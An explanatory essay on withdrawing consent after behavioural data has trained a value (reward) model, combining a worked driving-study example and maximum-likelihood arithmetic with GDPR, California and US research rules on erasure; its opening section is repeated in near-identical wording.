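# Withdrawing consent after behavioural data has shaped a model's learned values

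## How observed behaviour becomes learned values, and what a withdrawal can ask for

Some AI systems learn what people value from what people do. An organisation records the choices of people who take part in a study or use its service, then trains a model to give higher scores to the kinds of action they tended to choose. These records are behavioural data because they show what people did or chose, not what they said they value. The trained model is called a value model here, though most technical papers call it a reward model. A participant is anyone whose recorded behaviour was used to train it.

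When participants withdraw, they end the consent on which the use of their data rests. A withdrawal often comes with a request for erasure, meaning deletion of personal data, which is governed by Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The request goes to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Deleting a row from a database is routine, but the row may already have altered the numbers inside a model, and deleting it does not reverse that change.

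UK Biobank holds genetic and health data on half a million British residents, who may withdraw at any time. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) reprints an email in which UK Biobank told researchers that some participants no longer wanted their data used. One recipient, the Stanford professor James Zou, had already trained a model on the data, Fortune (2023) reported. According to the paper, researchers had trained thousands of classifiers on UK Biobank data.

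### From the log to the model that acts

Suppose a company that makes driving software recruits 1,000 drivers and has their cars record what they do when a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing. Each driver contributes 100 choices between giving way and driving on. Over all 100,000 choices, the drivers give way 70% of the time, and the model learns that average.

One of the drivers, participant P, gave way in only 20 of 100 choices. P and nine others in the study drive with hand controls. Because braking by hand may call for different judgements, the company has the model learn a separate rate for these ten drivers, which is also 70%, or 700 of their 1,000 choices. P's choices count towards both rates, but P is one of a thousand drivers in the overall rate and one of ten in the hand-control rate, so P's withdrawal can change the two rates by very different amounts.

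Driving data goes through several stages before it shapes how a self-driving car behaves. It starts as a log, with entries for time, place, speed and what the driver did. The company then infers a preference from each entry, for example that the driver preferred to give way rather than drive on in that situation. This is an interpretation, since nobody asked the driver. Next the company fits the value model to the inferred preferences. It then trains a policy, the model that acts or answers, to score well on the value model. In this example, the policy is the software that works the brakes. The company usually derives other models from the policy, such as a smaller copy for a cheaper car or a version fine-tuned (trained further on new data) for another country. Lineage is the record of which data went into which dataset, value model, policy and derived model.

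Chatbots are trained through a similar chain, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. Annotators see two responses to a prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developers train a reward model on the picks, then tune the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. In this set-up, the language model never trains on the picks themselves. Liu and colleagues wanted to remove misleading comparisons from a finished chatbot, but a comparison between two responses has the wrong form for a model that outputs one. They therefore altered the reward model first, then tuned the language model against the altered version. P's choices also reach the brakes only through the value model, so anyone who wants to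 undo their effect on the brakes has to deal with the value model too.

A model can learn values from behaviour that the participant never thought of as an answer. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, list sources from which a robot can learn values, including a person pushing the robot away, a person switching it off, and a row of shoes that someone has lined up by the door. They describe people as leaking information about what they want, so a participant may have contributed more than they remember.

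### How choices become numbers

To get from choices to values, engineers need an assumption about how the two connect. The usual one is that people tend to pick the better option, and do so more reliably the better it is. Jeon and colleagues give the standard formula. If r(c) is the value of option c to the person choosing, the probability of choosing c is

Pr(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / (the sum of exp(β · r) over all the options)

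The probability that a person chooses an option rises with the exponential of its value. The number β measures how consistently people choose the better option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that people choose at random when β is zero, and that their choices approach perfect consistency as β grows towards infinity. Researchers call this the Boltzmann-rational model. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), it is also called multinomial logit, or the Bradley-Terry model when the options come in pairs.

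With two options, only the gap in value matters. Let d be the value of giving way minus the value of driving on, and set β to 1. The formula then reduces to Pr(give way) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), so that a gap of zero means a 50% chance of giving way. The company looks for the gap that makes the recorded choices most probable, a method known as maximum likelihood. Writing p for the probability of giving way, it has to maximise

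70,000 · log(p) + 30,000 · log(1 − p)

The maximum is at p = 0.70, which gives d = ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85. The value model stores this one number for drivers in general. P's choices added 20 · log(p) + 80 · log(1 − p) to the sum. Fitted alone, they would have given a d of about −1.39, which ranks driving on above giving way.

Researchers can also use Bayesian inference, starting with a prior belief about what people's values might be and updating it with every choice. Jeon and colleagues note that the full update is often intractable, so in practice researchers approximate it or use maximum likelihood instead.

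Preference learning and inverse reinforcement learning are the two main families of method, and both can use this formula. They differ in what counts as an option. In preference learning from comparisons, the person sees two options and picks one. In inverse reinforcement learning, the person demonstrates a whole course of action, say a drive across town, and the algorithm treats it as a choice among all the drives the person could have made. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes this procedure as inverting a model of behaviour, which means assuming a rule that leads from values to actions and then working back from the actions to the values. In that setting, the exponent contains the long-run value of an action, including what the person can gain afterwards. The crossing log would suit either treatment. In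 a small grid world that Jeon and colleagues use as an illustration, a demonstration rules out more candidate value functions than a comparison does, so a single recorded demonstration can affect the result more than a single recorded pick.

All of this depends on the assumed rule being roughly right. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) points out that if the rule can't explain how people act when their values are known, nobody can infer the correct values from their actions alone. Perhaps P gave way so rarely because hand controls make a late stop risky, and P cares about pedestrians as much as anyone. The 80 refusals would still lower the fitted estimate of how much giving way is worth. Engineers also usually fix one β for all the feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes adjusting β instead, in effect giving less weight to the choices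 that bias has probably distorted. The engineers therefore partly decide how much P's log matters.

Real value models are far bigger than the one in the driving example. Developers usually build a chatbot's reward model by adding one layer to a whole language model, as Liu and colleagues describe, so it has roughly as many parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training sets) as the language model. No single weight in it holds "the rate at which people give way". In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), France's data protection authority, CNIL, describes the contribution of each piece of data to such a network as diffuse, and the methods for tracing it as still a matter of research. The driving example shows how to calculate one person's share in a learned value, but not how hard that share is to find in a large network.

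### What the participant may be asking for

A letter from P that says only "I withdraw, please remove my data" could mean four things.

| Request | What the company does | What can stay as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Stop collecting | Switches off the recording in P's car | The 100 logged choices and everything trained on them |
| Delete the records | Erases P's entries in the log and in copies of it | Both learned rates, the policy and its descendants |
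| Leave the data out of future training | Drops P's entries from every later training run | The stored records and the models that already exist |
| Remove the influence | Brings the value model, the policy and derived models to where they would be without P | The stored records, unless P asks for deletion too |

Data can be left out of training without being deleted. *When Unlearning Fails* (2026), a paper on networks of AI agents that learn from records of their own activity, proposes quarantining records that could carry unwanted influence back into training. A quarantined record stays on the machine that holds it and can return to training once its risk score has dropped. The paper explicitly distinguishes this containment from deletion. Deletion can also involve more than one store. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, removes a deleted conversation from its back-end storage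 within 30 days, but if the user has allowed training, it may keep de-identified data in its training pipelines for up to five years, so it helps to ask specifically about training copies when requesting deletion.

Companies commonly offer only to leave data out of later training. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* states this unusually clearly. When a user turns the training setting off, the company stops using new chats for training and keeps stored ones out of future training runs, except for conversations that its safety classifiers flag. The data remains in models it has already trained and in training that has already started. LinkedIn's FAQ likewise stated that opting out "does not affect training that has already taken place" (Fortune, 2024). LinkedIn still had this limit a year later, according to Windows Latest's *LinkedIn AI training on personal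 data* (2025).

Research studies tend to go further in removing records, but they are no clearer about trained models. UK Biobank gives participants three withdrawal options: no further contact, no further access (it gathers nothing new but researchers keep using what they have), and no further use, under which it destroys the participant's information and samples. None of these options mentions trained models. Enforcement has become stricter. UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP* announced that from 1 April 2026 DNAnexus, which handles withdrawals on its research platform, would cut researchers off from files and databases containing a withdrawn participant's data until they complete an update. UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* allows researchers to keep the parameters they have trained on participants' data, and to share the trained model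 unless it could reproduce data on individual participants or serve as a substitute for it. It gives no instructions for when one of those participants later withdraws. Our Future Health, another British study, explains in *How can I leave the programme?* that after a full withdrawal it destroys data and samples, except what it must keep for purposes such as auditing, and that it cannot remove them from certain research.

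In the driving study, the company could honour every other request and still leave P's influence in place. It switches off P's recorder, erases the 100 entries and removes P from the list for the next training run. The value model still holds 0.85, which the company computed with P's choices included, and the brakes still rely on it. The next run may not fix this. If the company trains from scratch on the other 999 drivers, the new model is free of P's influence. If it fine-tunes the existing weights on new drivers, which costs less, it can truthfully say that P's data played no part in the new training, but the starting weights still carry what P contributed. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) emphasises this continued development and concludes that people cannot meaningfully withdraw consent once training has used their data. I think that is too strong, at least as a statement about what is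 possible. Ginart and colleagues observe that every learning algorithm allows deletion by retraining on the remaining data, so the obstacle is mostly the cost of retraining.

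## How observed behaviour becomes learned values, and what a withdrawal can ask for

Some AI systems learn what people value from what people do. An organisation records the choices of people who take part in a study or use its service, then trains a model to give higher scores to the kinds of action those people tended to choose. These records are behavioural data, which show what a person did or chose rather than what they said they value. The trained model is a value model, which most technical papers call a reward model. A participant is a person whose recorded behaviour was used to train it.

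When participants withdraw, they end the consent that allowed the use of their data. They often also ask the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, to erase their personal data. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs these requests. Deleting a row from a database is routine, but the row may already have changed the numbers inside a model, and deleting it does not reverse that change.

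UK Biobank, a medical research database, holds genetic and health data on half a million British residents, who may leave at any time. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) reprints an email in which UK Biobank notified researchers that some participants no longer wanted their data used. One recipient, the Stanford professor James Zou, had already trained a model on Biobank data (Fortune, 2023). According to Ginart and colleagues, researchers had trained thousands of classifiers on the same resource.

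### From the log to the model that acts

Suppose a company that makes driving software recruits 1,000 drivers and has their cars record whether they give way or drive on when a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing. Each driver contributes 100 choices. Over all 100,000, the drivers gave way 70% of the time, and the model learns that average.

One driver, participant P, gave way in only 20 of 100 choices. P drives with hand controls, as do nine others in the study. Because braking by hand may call for different judgements, the company has the model learn a separate rate for those ten drivers. This rate is also 70%, or 700 of their 1,000 choices. P's choices count towards both rates, but P is one of a thousand drivers in the overall rate and one of ten in the hand-control rate, so P's leaving can affect the two rates very differently.

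Driving data changes form several times before it affects how a self-driving car behaves. It starts as a log of time, place, speed and what the driver did. The company then reads each entry as a preference: in this situation, this driver ranked giving way above driving on, or the reverse. That is already an interpretation, since nobody asked the driver. Next the company fits the value model to the inferred preferences. It then trains a policy, the model that acts or answers, to score well on the value model. Here the policy is the software that works the brakes. The company may also derive other models from the policy, such as a smaller copy for a cheaper car or a version fine-tuned (trained further on new data) for another country. Engineers use the word "lineage" for the record of which data went into which dataset, value model, policy and derived model.

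Chatbots are trained through a similar chain of steps, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. Annotators see two responses to a prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developers train a reward model on these picks, then tune the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The language model therefore never trains on the picks themselves. This mattered when Liu and colleagues wanted to remove the influence of misleading comparisons from a finished chatbot. A comparison involves two responses, but the language model outputs only one, so they altered the reward model first and then tuned the language model against the altered version. P's choices likewise affect the brakes only through the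 value model, so anyone who wants to undo that effect has to deal with both the value model and the brakes.

A model can learn values from behaviour that the participant never thought of as an answer. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) survey the evidence from which a robot can learn values, including a person pushing the robot away or switching it off, and a pair of shoes that someone has lined up. They describe people as leaking information about what they want. A participant may therefore have contributed more than they remember.

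### How choices become numbers

To get from choices to values, engineers need an assumption about how the two connect. The usual one is that people tend to pick the better option, and do so more reliably the better it is. Jeon and colleagues give the standard formula. If r(c) is the value of option c to the person choosing, the probability of choosing c is

Pr(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / (the sum of exp(β · r) over all the options)

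In the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability that a person chooses an option rises with the exponential of its value. The parameter β measures how consistently people choose the better option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that people choose at random when β is zero and always take the best option as β grows towards infinity. The model is also called multinomial logit, or the Bradley-Terry model when the options come in pairs, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

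With two options, only the gap in value matters. Let d be the value of giving way minus the value of driving on, and set β to 1. The formula then reduces to Pr(give way) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), so that a gap of zero means a 50% chance of giving way. The company looks for the gap that makes the recorded choices most probable, a method known as maximum likelihood. Writing p for the probability of giving way, it has to maximise

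70,000 · log(p) + 30,000 · log(1 − p)

The maximum is at p = 0.70, which gives a gap of d = ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85. The value model holds this one number for drivers in general. P's choices contributed 20 · log(p) + 80 · log(1 − p) to the sum. Fitted alone, they would have given a gap of about −1.39, which ranks driving on above giving way.

Researchers can also take a Bayesian approach, starting with a prior belief about people's values and updating it with every choice. Jeon and colleagues note that the full update is often intractable, so in practice people approximate it or settle for maximum likelihood.

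Preference learning and inverse reinforcement learning can both use this formula, but they define the options differently. In preference learning, the person typically sees two options and picks one. In inverse reinforcement learning, the person demonstrates a whole course of action, say a drive across town, and the algorithm treats it as a choice among all the drives the person could have made. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes this as inverting a model of behaviour, where the algorithm assumes a rule that leads from values to actions and then works back from the actions to the values. The exponent there contains the long-run value of an action, including what the person can gain afterwards. The crossing log would suit either method. In a small grid world that Jeon and colleagues use as an illustration,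 a demonstration rules out more candidate value functions than a comparison does, so one recorded demonstration can shape the result more than one recorded comparison.

All of this depends on the assumed rule being roughly right. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if the rule can't explain how people act even when their values are known, nobody can infer the correct values from actions alone. Perhaps P rarely gave way because hand controls make a late stop risky, and P cares about pedestrians as much as anyone. The fit would still count the 80 refusals as evidence that giving way is worth less. Engineers also usually fix a single β for the overall noisiness of the feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes adjusting it instead, which in effect gives less weight to choices that bias has probably distorted. Engineers therefore partly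 decide how much P's log matters.

Real value models are far bigger than the one in the driving example. Developers usually build a reward model for a chatbot by taking a whole language model and adding one layer on top, as Liu and colleagues describe, so it has roughly as many parameters as the language model (parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts). No single weight in it holds "the rate at which people give way". In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), France's data protection authority, CNIL, describes the contribution of each piece of data to such a network as diffuse, and the methods for tracing it as still a matter of research. The driving example shows the arithmetic of one person's share in a learned value, but not how hard that share is to find in a large network.

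### What the participant may be asking for

A letter from P that reads only "I withdraw, please remove my data" could mean four things.

| Request | What the company does | What can stay as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Stop collecting | Switches off the recording in P's car | The 100 logged choices and everything trained on them |
| Delete the records | Erases P's entries in the log and in copies of it | Both learned rates, the policy and its descendants |
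| Leave the data out of future training | Drops P's entries from every later training run | The stored records and the models that already exist |
| Remove the influence | Brings the value model, the policy and derived models to where they would be without P | The stored records, unless P asks for deletion too |

Data can be left out of training without being deleted. *When Unlearning Fails* (2026), a paper on networks of AI agents, proposes quarantining records that could carry unwanted influence back into training. A quarantined record stays on the machine that holds it and can return to training once its score has dropped below a threshold. The paper explicitly distinguishes this containment from deletion. Deletion can also involve more than one store. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, removes a deleted conversation from its back-end storage within 30 days, but where users have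 allowed training, it may keep de-identified data in its training pipelines for up to five years. Anyone requesting deletion should therefore ask specifically about training copies.

Some companies offer only to leave data out of later training. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, when a user turns the training setting off, the company stops using new chats for training and keeps stored ones out of future runs, with an exception for conversations that its safety classifiers flag. The data remains in models it has already trained and in training that has already started. LinkedIn applied the same limit in 2024, when its FAQ stated that opting out "does not affect training that has already taken place" (Fortune, 2024), and still applied it a year later, according to Windows Latest's *LinkedIn AI training on personal data* (2025).

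Health studies can offer fuller withdrawal of records, but they are no clearer about trained models. UK Biobank gives participants three options: no further contact, no further access (it gathers nothing new, but researchers keep using existing data), and no further use, under which it destroys the participant's information and samples. None of these options mentions trained models. Enforcement has become stricter, but only for files and databases. UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP* announced that from 1 April 2026 DNAnexus, the company that handles withdrawals on its research platform, would block researchers' access to any files or databases containing a withdrawn participant's data until the researchers complete an update. Under UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, researchers may keep the parameters they have trained on participants'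 data. They may also share the trained model, unless it could reproduce data on individual participants or serve as a substitute for it. The note has no instructions for when one of those participants later withdraws. Our Future Health, another British study, promises in *How can I leave the programme?* to destroy data and samples on a full withdrawal, except what it must keep for purposes such as auditing, and warns that it cannot remove them from certain research.

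In the driving study, the company could honour every other request and still leave P's influence in place. It could switch off P's recorder, erase the 100 entries and remove P from the list for the next training run. The value model would still hold 0.85, which the company computed with P's choices included, and the brakes would still use that number. Training the next model from scratch on the other 999 drivers would remove P's influence from it. But if the company fine-tunes the existing weights on new drivers, it starts from weights that still carry P's influence, even though it can truthfully say that P's data played no part in the new training.

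*Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) concludes that people cannot meaningfully withdraw consent once training has used their data, because of this continued development and the trace that stays in the parameters. That conclusion is too strong if it means withdrawal is impossible. As Ginart and colleagues observe, every learning algorithm allows deletion by retraining on the remaining data. The obstacle is the cost of retraining.

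They also supply the usual definition of success: after removal, the model should look as if the company had trained it only on everyone else's data. A leave-one-out comparison shows what a participant changed by comparing training with and without their data. This definition of success is narrower than "remove my influence" may suggest. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates reversing the effect of particular examples, which it calls untraining, from removing a whole pattern or behaviour that the examples represent. A privacy request calls for untraining. Other drivers in the study also refuse to give way at times, and a model trained without P's data would still have learned from them, so P has no claim to have that knowledge removed.

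P's data can leave two kinds of trace in the model. Memorisation means that the weights store information about a particular participant that someone can extract. Aggregate influence is a participant's effect on values learned from many people, whether or not anyone can recover information about that participant. For example, P's 20 out of 100 helped set the overall rate of 70%, but nobody can work out P's figure from that rate alone. Whether the law covers both forms is disputed, so controllers have reason to say plainly what they have and haven't done. CNIL recommends that controllers tell people whether they have interpreted a request as being about the training data or the model, especially when they change the dataset but leave the existing model as it is.

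## What the participant is entitled to withdraw

P's rights over the driving log depend first on the company's legal basis for using it. Under the GDPR, a controller needs one of six legal bases to process personal data. These include consent, a public-interest task laid down in law, and a legitimate interest, meaning a lawful aim that requires the data and that the person's own interests do not outweigh.

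A signed study form does not show which legal basis the company chose for using the data. Research ethics often requires consent to take part, and a study can collect that consent while relying on another basis for its use of the data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) treats consent to take part and consent to data processing as separate. (The EDPB is the European Data Protection Board, on which Europe's national data protection authorities sit.) One form may ask for both, as long as people can tell the requests apart. If P agreed only to take part, withdrawing ends P's participation but does not trigger the erasure rule for withdrawn consent. P would have to object to the processing instead, a separate right with a different test.

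### When consent was the legal basis

Article 7(3) allows P to withdraw consent at any time. Whatever the company lawfully did before then stays lawful, including recording the 100 choices and training on them. From then on, it must stop all processing that relied on P's consent. Under Article 17(1)(b), P can also have the data erased unless another legal basis supports keeping it. The EDPB adds that the controller may anonymise the data instead of deleting it, and that the person should receive confirmation of the erasure. The preferences the company inferred from the log are also about P, so erasing only the raw entries would not be enough.

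A company that wants to keep the log after P's letter arrives can't simply switch to another legal basis. *Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications* (2024) considers a user called Alice and concludes that after she withdraws consent, a company may not automatically claim a legitimate interest in her data. The final version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR*, adopted on 10 November 2026, supports this conclusion. Under the guidelines, a controller should assess and document its legitimate interest before processing begins, and must check that it couldn't achieve its aim just as effectively by less intrusive means. With 999 other drivers in the log, the company would struggle to show that it needs P's choices to learn how drivers in general behave.

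After P withdraws consent, the company can still rely on a different legal basis if that basis applied all along. If traffic law obliges the company to keep records of a collision, it can keep the relevant minutes of P's log for that purpose, but that duty would not entitle it to train on them.

P's hand controls make switching to another legal basis even harder. Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to health data, and the EDPB extends this protection to sensitive information that someone could deduce from other data. A log that marks P as a hand-control driver probably qualifies. The company then needs an Article 9 exemption as well as a legal basis. If the exemption was P's explicit consent, the withdrawal ended it, and a legitimate interest can't replace it. The company would have to find another exemption, such as a national law that permits the research.

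### When the company relied on something else

If the company relied on a legitimate interest or a public task from the start, P can object under Article 21, giving reasons that relate to P's own situation. The company must then stop unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds that override P's interests. The EDPB mentions a rare disease as a circumstance that could count, if it makes someone identifiable even after researchers replace the name with a code. One of ten hand-control drivers in a study is in a similar position. If the objection succeeds, a request for erasure should normally succeed too.

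The right to object is also more limited in research. Under Article 21(6) of the GDPR, a controller can reject an objection when it needs the data for a task in the public interest. The EDPB extends this to private controllers whose legitimate interest coincides with a public one, but they must show that the processing is strictly necessary at the time of the request.

In *Bisdom Gent*, a case pending before the EU's Court of Justice, a man who had left the Catholic Church asked the Diocese of Ghent to erase him from its baptismal register. The diocese crossed out his details but left them readable, and Belgium's data protection authority ordered it to erase them. On 1 October 2026 Advocate General Laila Medina, who advises the court but cannot bind it, took the view that a person who objects can seek erasure from such a register, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap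 Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The national court would have to decide whether the Church has compelling grounds to refuse. If the Church has none, it would have to obscure the identifying details but could keep the date and place of the baptism, provided they no longer identify him. In the driving study, the same approach would let the company keep a note that somebody drove on at a crossing, as long as nobody could connect it to P.

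### When a study can refuse erasure

Under Article 17(3)(d), a controller can refuse erasure if it needs the data for scientific research and deletion would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The EDPB reads this exception narrowly and expects the controller to look at each request individually. In its example of a justified refusal, an institute studies how an open-source program developed, using a record that names every contributor. A developer who has changed his first name asks the institute to delete an entry under his old name. The institute may refuse, because its research depends on an accurate history of who did what.

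Losing one person's data may do little harm to a study of many people, but the EDPB thinks a refusal is more likely to be justified when a study has only a few participants and each is important to the outcome. The company would find it hard to claim that losing P's data seriously impairs the overall rate, but would have a better case for the hand-control rate. The exception is therefore strongest where P's data has shaped the learned value most, which is also where P may have most reason to want the data gone. A refusal is also easier to defend while a long-term study of trends is still running.

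None of this helps the company unless it is doing scientific research. The EDPB lists six signs of such research: a methodical approach, ethical standards, verifiable results, independence, the aim of adding to society's knowledge, and a potential scientific contribution. A project that shows all six can be presumed to qualify. If some are missing, the organisation running it must justify the label. Commercial funding doesn't rule a project out. Legal 500's *The Concept Of Scientific Research In Data Protection Law* (2026) applies the list to AI and concludes that a documented test of a new training method has a stronger claim to be research than routine product optimisation does. A company tuning its brakes for next year's model looks more like it is doing routine optimisation. The EDPB's *Scientific research* (2026), a short summary for organisations, suggests they ask whether a project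 is "purely an internal data analytics exercise".

What counts as scientific research under the GDPR may change, because the European Commission proposed adding a definition in November 2025, as Wyber (2026) reports in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*. On 21 October 2026, the EU's member states agreed a negotiating position on the wider package that also includes a common definition, but negotiations can't start until the European Parliament adopts its own position. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 already covers research that can reasonably be described as scientific, whether commercial or not, according to Society for Computers and Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

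The Guidelines 1/2026 are not final. The EDPB adopted them for public consultation on 15 April 2026, and the consultation closed on 25 June. Legal 500 still described them as non-final on 20 November. They are a good indication of how regulators think, but a controller should check for a final text before relying on them to refuse a request.

### Broad and dynamic consent

Researchers often can't specify at the start everything they will do with a study's data. The EDPB accepts two ways of dealing with this, and what a participant can withdraw depends on which one the researchers use.

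Under broad consent, people agree to a defined area of research before individual projects exist. "Scientific research" is too vague a description of that area, but "research on how drivers behave around pedestrians" could be specific enough. To make up for the missing detail, the controller should publish information about each project as it arises, so that people can decide whether to withdraw. It should also consider safeguards such as an independent oversight body or a time limit on consent.

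A time limit on consent has a narrower effect than a withdrawal. In one of the EDPB's examples, a network of hospitals collects patient data for research under a consent that lasts five years. After that, the hospitals stop adding new data unless the patient agrees again, but researchers can keep using the old data for a further period that the hospitals have specified. If a patient withdraws consent, researchers must also stop using the old data, unless another legal basis applies.

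Under dynamic consent, the controller asks participants for consent again as new projects or stages develop. The company could ask P separately about recording the choices, fitting the value model and adapting the software for another country. P could then refuse only the adaptation. Refusing a new stage leaves the earlier consents in force, so a participant who wants everything to stop has to make that clear.

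### Is running the model past or continuing processing?

The training stays lawful, but people disagree about whether the company can lawfully keep the trained model and run it in its cars.

On one view, set out for chatbots in *Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications*, the model is the finished product of lawful work. A person's right to erasure doesn't extend to the model if the company used their data only for training and nobody has found a prompt that shows the model memorised it. If the person can demonstrate how the model reveals their data, the provider has to remove the data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) is more cautious. It notes that machine learning researchers often assume Article 17 covers trained models as well as training data, but that how the article applies to models is still under discussion. Requiring a provider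 to erase a whole model because one person asked would probably be an extreme reading of the article.

*Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) reaches the opposite conclusion. A trained model processes personal data when it makes new inferences, and withdrawal forbids further processing. So withdrawing consent to the processing of data encoded in a model "requires deconstructing the model". In practice that might mean retraining repeatedly, which would use computing resources and harm the environment. Ginart and colleagues likewise cite legal scholars who thought continuing to use a system trained on deleted data could be illegal on some interpretations.

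The argument from inference has a gap. When one of the company's cars approaches a crossing, the software processes data about the pedestrian in front of it, but it processes P's data only if the weights still contain some. If they do, storing that data is already processing, so the argument doesn't depend on inference. The EDPB gives further storage as an example of continued processing that needs a legal basis after withdrawal.

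The two camps disagree mostly about whether the model contains P's personal data, and much less about when processing ends. If it does contain P's data, Article 7(3) protects the training run but not the copy of the model the company still holds. If it doesn't, Article 17 gives P no claim against the model, however recently the company trained it.

The test proposed for Alice also has a practical weakness. Alice can prompt a chatbot and read its output, but P can't question a braking system and has no access to the value model behind it. If P had to prove memorisation before the company acted, P would need evidence that only the company holds. That would be hard to reconcile with the GDPR's accountability principle, which requires a controller to be able to demonstrate its own compliance.

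Lawful training doesn't settle whether later use is lawful, either. In slides for a webinar, the EDPB (2025) treated the effect of unlawful development on a model's later operation as a separate question. If regulators examine a model's operation separately when its training broke the law, a company can hardly assume that lawful training makes all later use lawful.

If the company refits the value model after P's letter with P's entries still in the log, that is new processing, whatever the status of the old weights. The company may not even have consent for it from the drivers who stayed. *Building Legal Datasets* (2021) warns that consent to "training ML models" may not cover maintaining or updating a model after its release.

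### California and the United States research rules

California gives people a right to deletion that doesn't depend on consent. Under section 1798.105 of the California Consumer Privacy Act, a consumer can ask a business to delete personal information it collected from them. The business can refuse on several grounds, including one that resembles the European research exception. It covers public or peer-reviewed research that deletion would seriously impair, if the consumer gave informed consent to the research. The Act applies to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, so it wouldn't normally cover a university running the crossing study. It also exempts clinical trials and other biomedical studies that follow the federal rules for research on people.

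A 2024 law, AB 1008, amended the Act's definition of personal information to state that it can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as AI systems that can output personal information. If a chatbot can recite someone's home address, AB 1008 removes the argument that a model can never contain personal information. The GDPR has no comparable sentence about AI.

It probably helps P much less. The company's software outputs a decision to brake, not information about any driver. A business could also argue that a value it inferred is not information it collected from the consumer. AB 1008 changed only the definition, so it doesn't specify how to delete something from a model, or how thoroughly.

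The federal research rules are more favourable to researchers. Under the Common Rule, which governs most federally funded research on people, researchers must tell participants that they can stop taking part at any time without penalty. In 2010 guidance, the federal Office for Human Research Protections interpreted this as allowing researchers to keep and analyse data they collected before a participant withdrew. This applies even if the data identifies the person, provided that the analysis is part of the protocol an ethics board approved. Researchers may destroy the data if the participant asks, but the rule doesn't require them to.

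The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes further for the clinical trials it regulates, requiring that data collected before a participant withdraws stay in the trial's database. Patients may leave a trial because a drug harmed them or did nothing, and if their results were removed, the drug would look better than it is. Withdrawals could bias the driving study in a similar way if drivers who rarely give way were also the most likely to withdraw.

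An American university could therefore switch off P's recorder today and still use P's 100 choices to fit its value model next month, if its approved protocol described that analysis. A European company that relied on P's consent would need another legal basis to do the same.

### What the moral right covers

The ethical right to withdraw began with experiments on people's bodies. Under the Nuremberg Code, written after the trials of Nazi doctors, participants could end an experiment once their physical or mental state made continuing seem impossible to them. *The evolution of withdrawal* contrasts this narrow permission with the modern idea of a right that, in the philosopher Søren Holm's words, is "unconditional and requires no explanation or justification".

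Later codes dropped Nuremberg's condition. *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* quotes one of them, the World Medical Association's Declaration of Taipei, which lets people have their identifiable data withdrawn from a health database at any time. This right covers future use of the data and doesn't require anyone to undo existing results.

Philosophers disagree about whether a participant can give up the right to withdraw. In *Against the Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research* (2008), Eric Chwang argues that people sometimes can, because we normally let people waive their rights and research has no special feature that should stop them. He considers the risk of exploitation, researchers' access to participants' bodies, and the irreversibility of some effects, and finds none of these sufficient to rule out a waiver. Terrance McConnell defends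 the opposite view in *The Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research* (2010). He argues that researchers aren't entitled to hold participants to a promise to stay until the end.

This matters most in studies where leaving is dangerous, such as infection-challenge studies, in which researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers. Anyone who leaves early could fall seriously ill or infect other people. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* describes the right to withdraw as widely endorsed despite these risks, though its practical implications are contested. Chwang's position would at least allow volunteers to commit in advance to staying.

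In the driving study, McConnell's argument supports P's freedom to switch off the recorder, even if P signed a promise to finish. It doesn't directly support a claim on the value model, because the company isn't keeping P in the study by keeping an average to which P contributed. European law is closer to McConnell than to Chwang on waivers, since Article 7(3) allows withdrawal at any time and provides no way to waive that right. But withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, so Article 7(3) doesn't directly support a claim on the model either.

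In *The Right to Withdraw from Research* (2010), G. Owen Schaefer and Alan Wertheimer consider several reasons for the right. Participants know less than the researchers, can't be sure how a study will turn out, and have few other ways to limit their exposure if it goes badly. They may also face unwanted intrusion on their bodies. The public may trust research more if people know they can leave.

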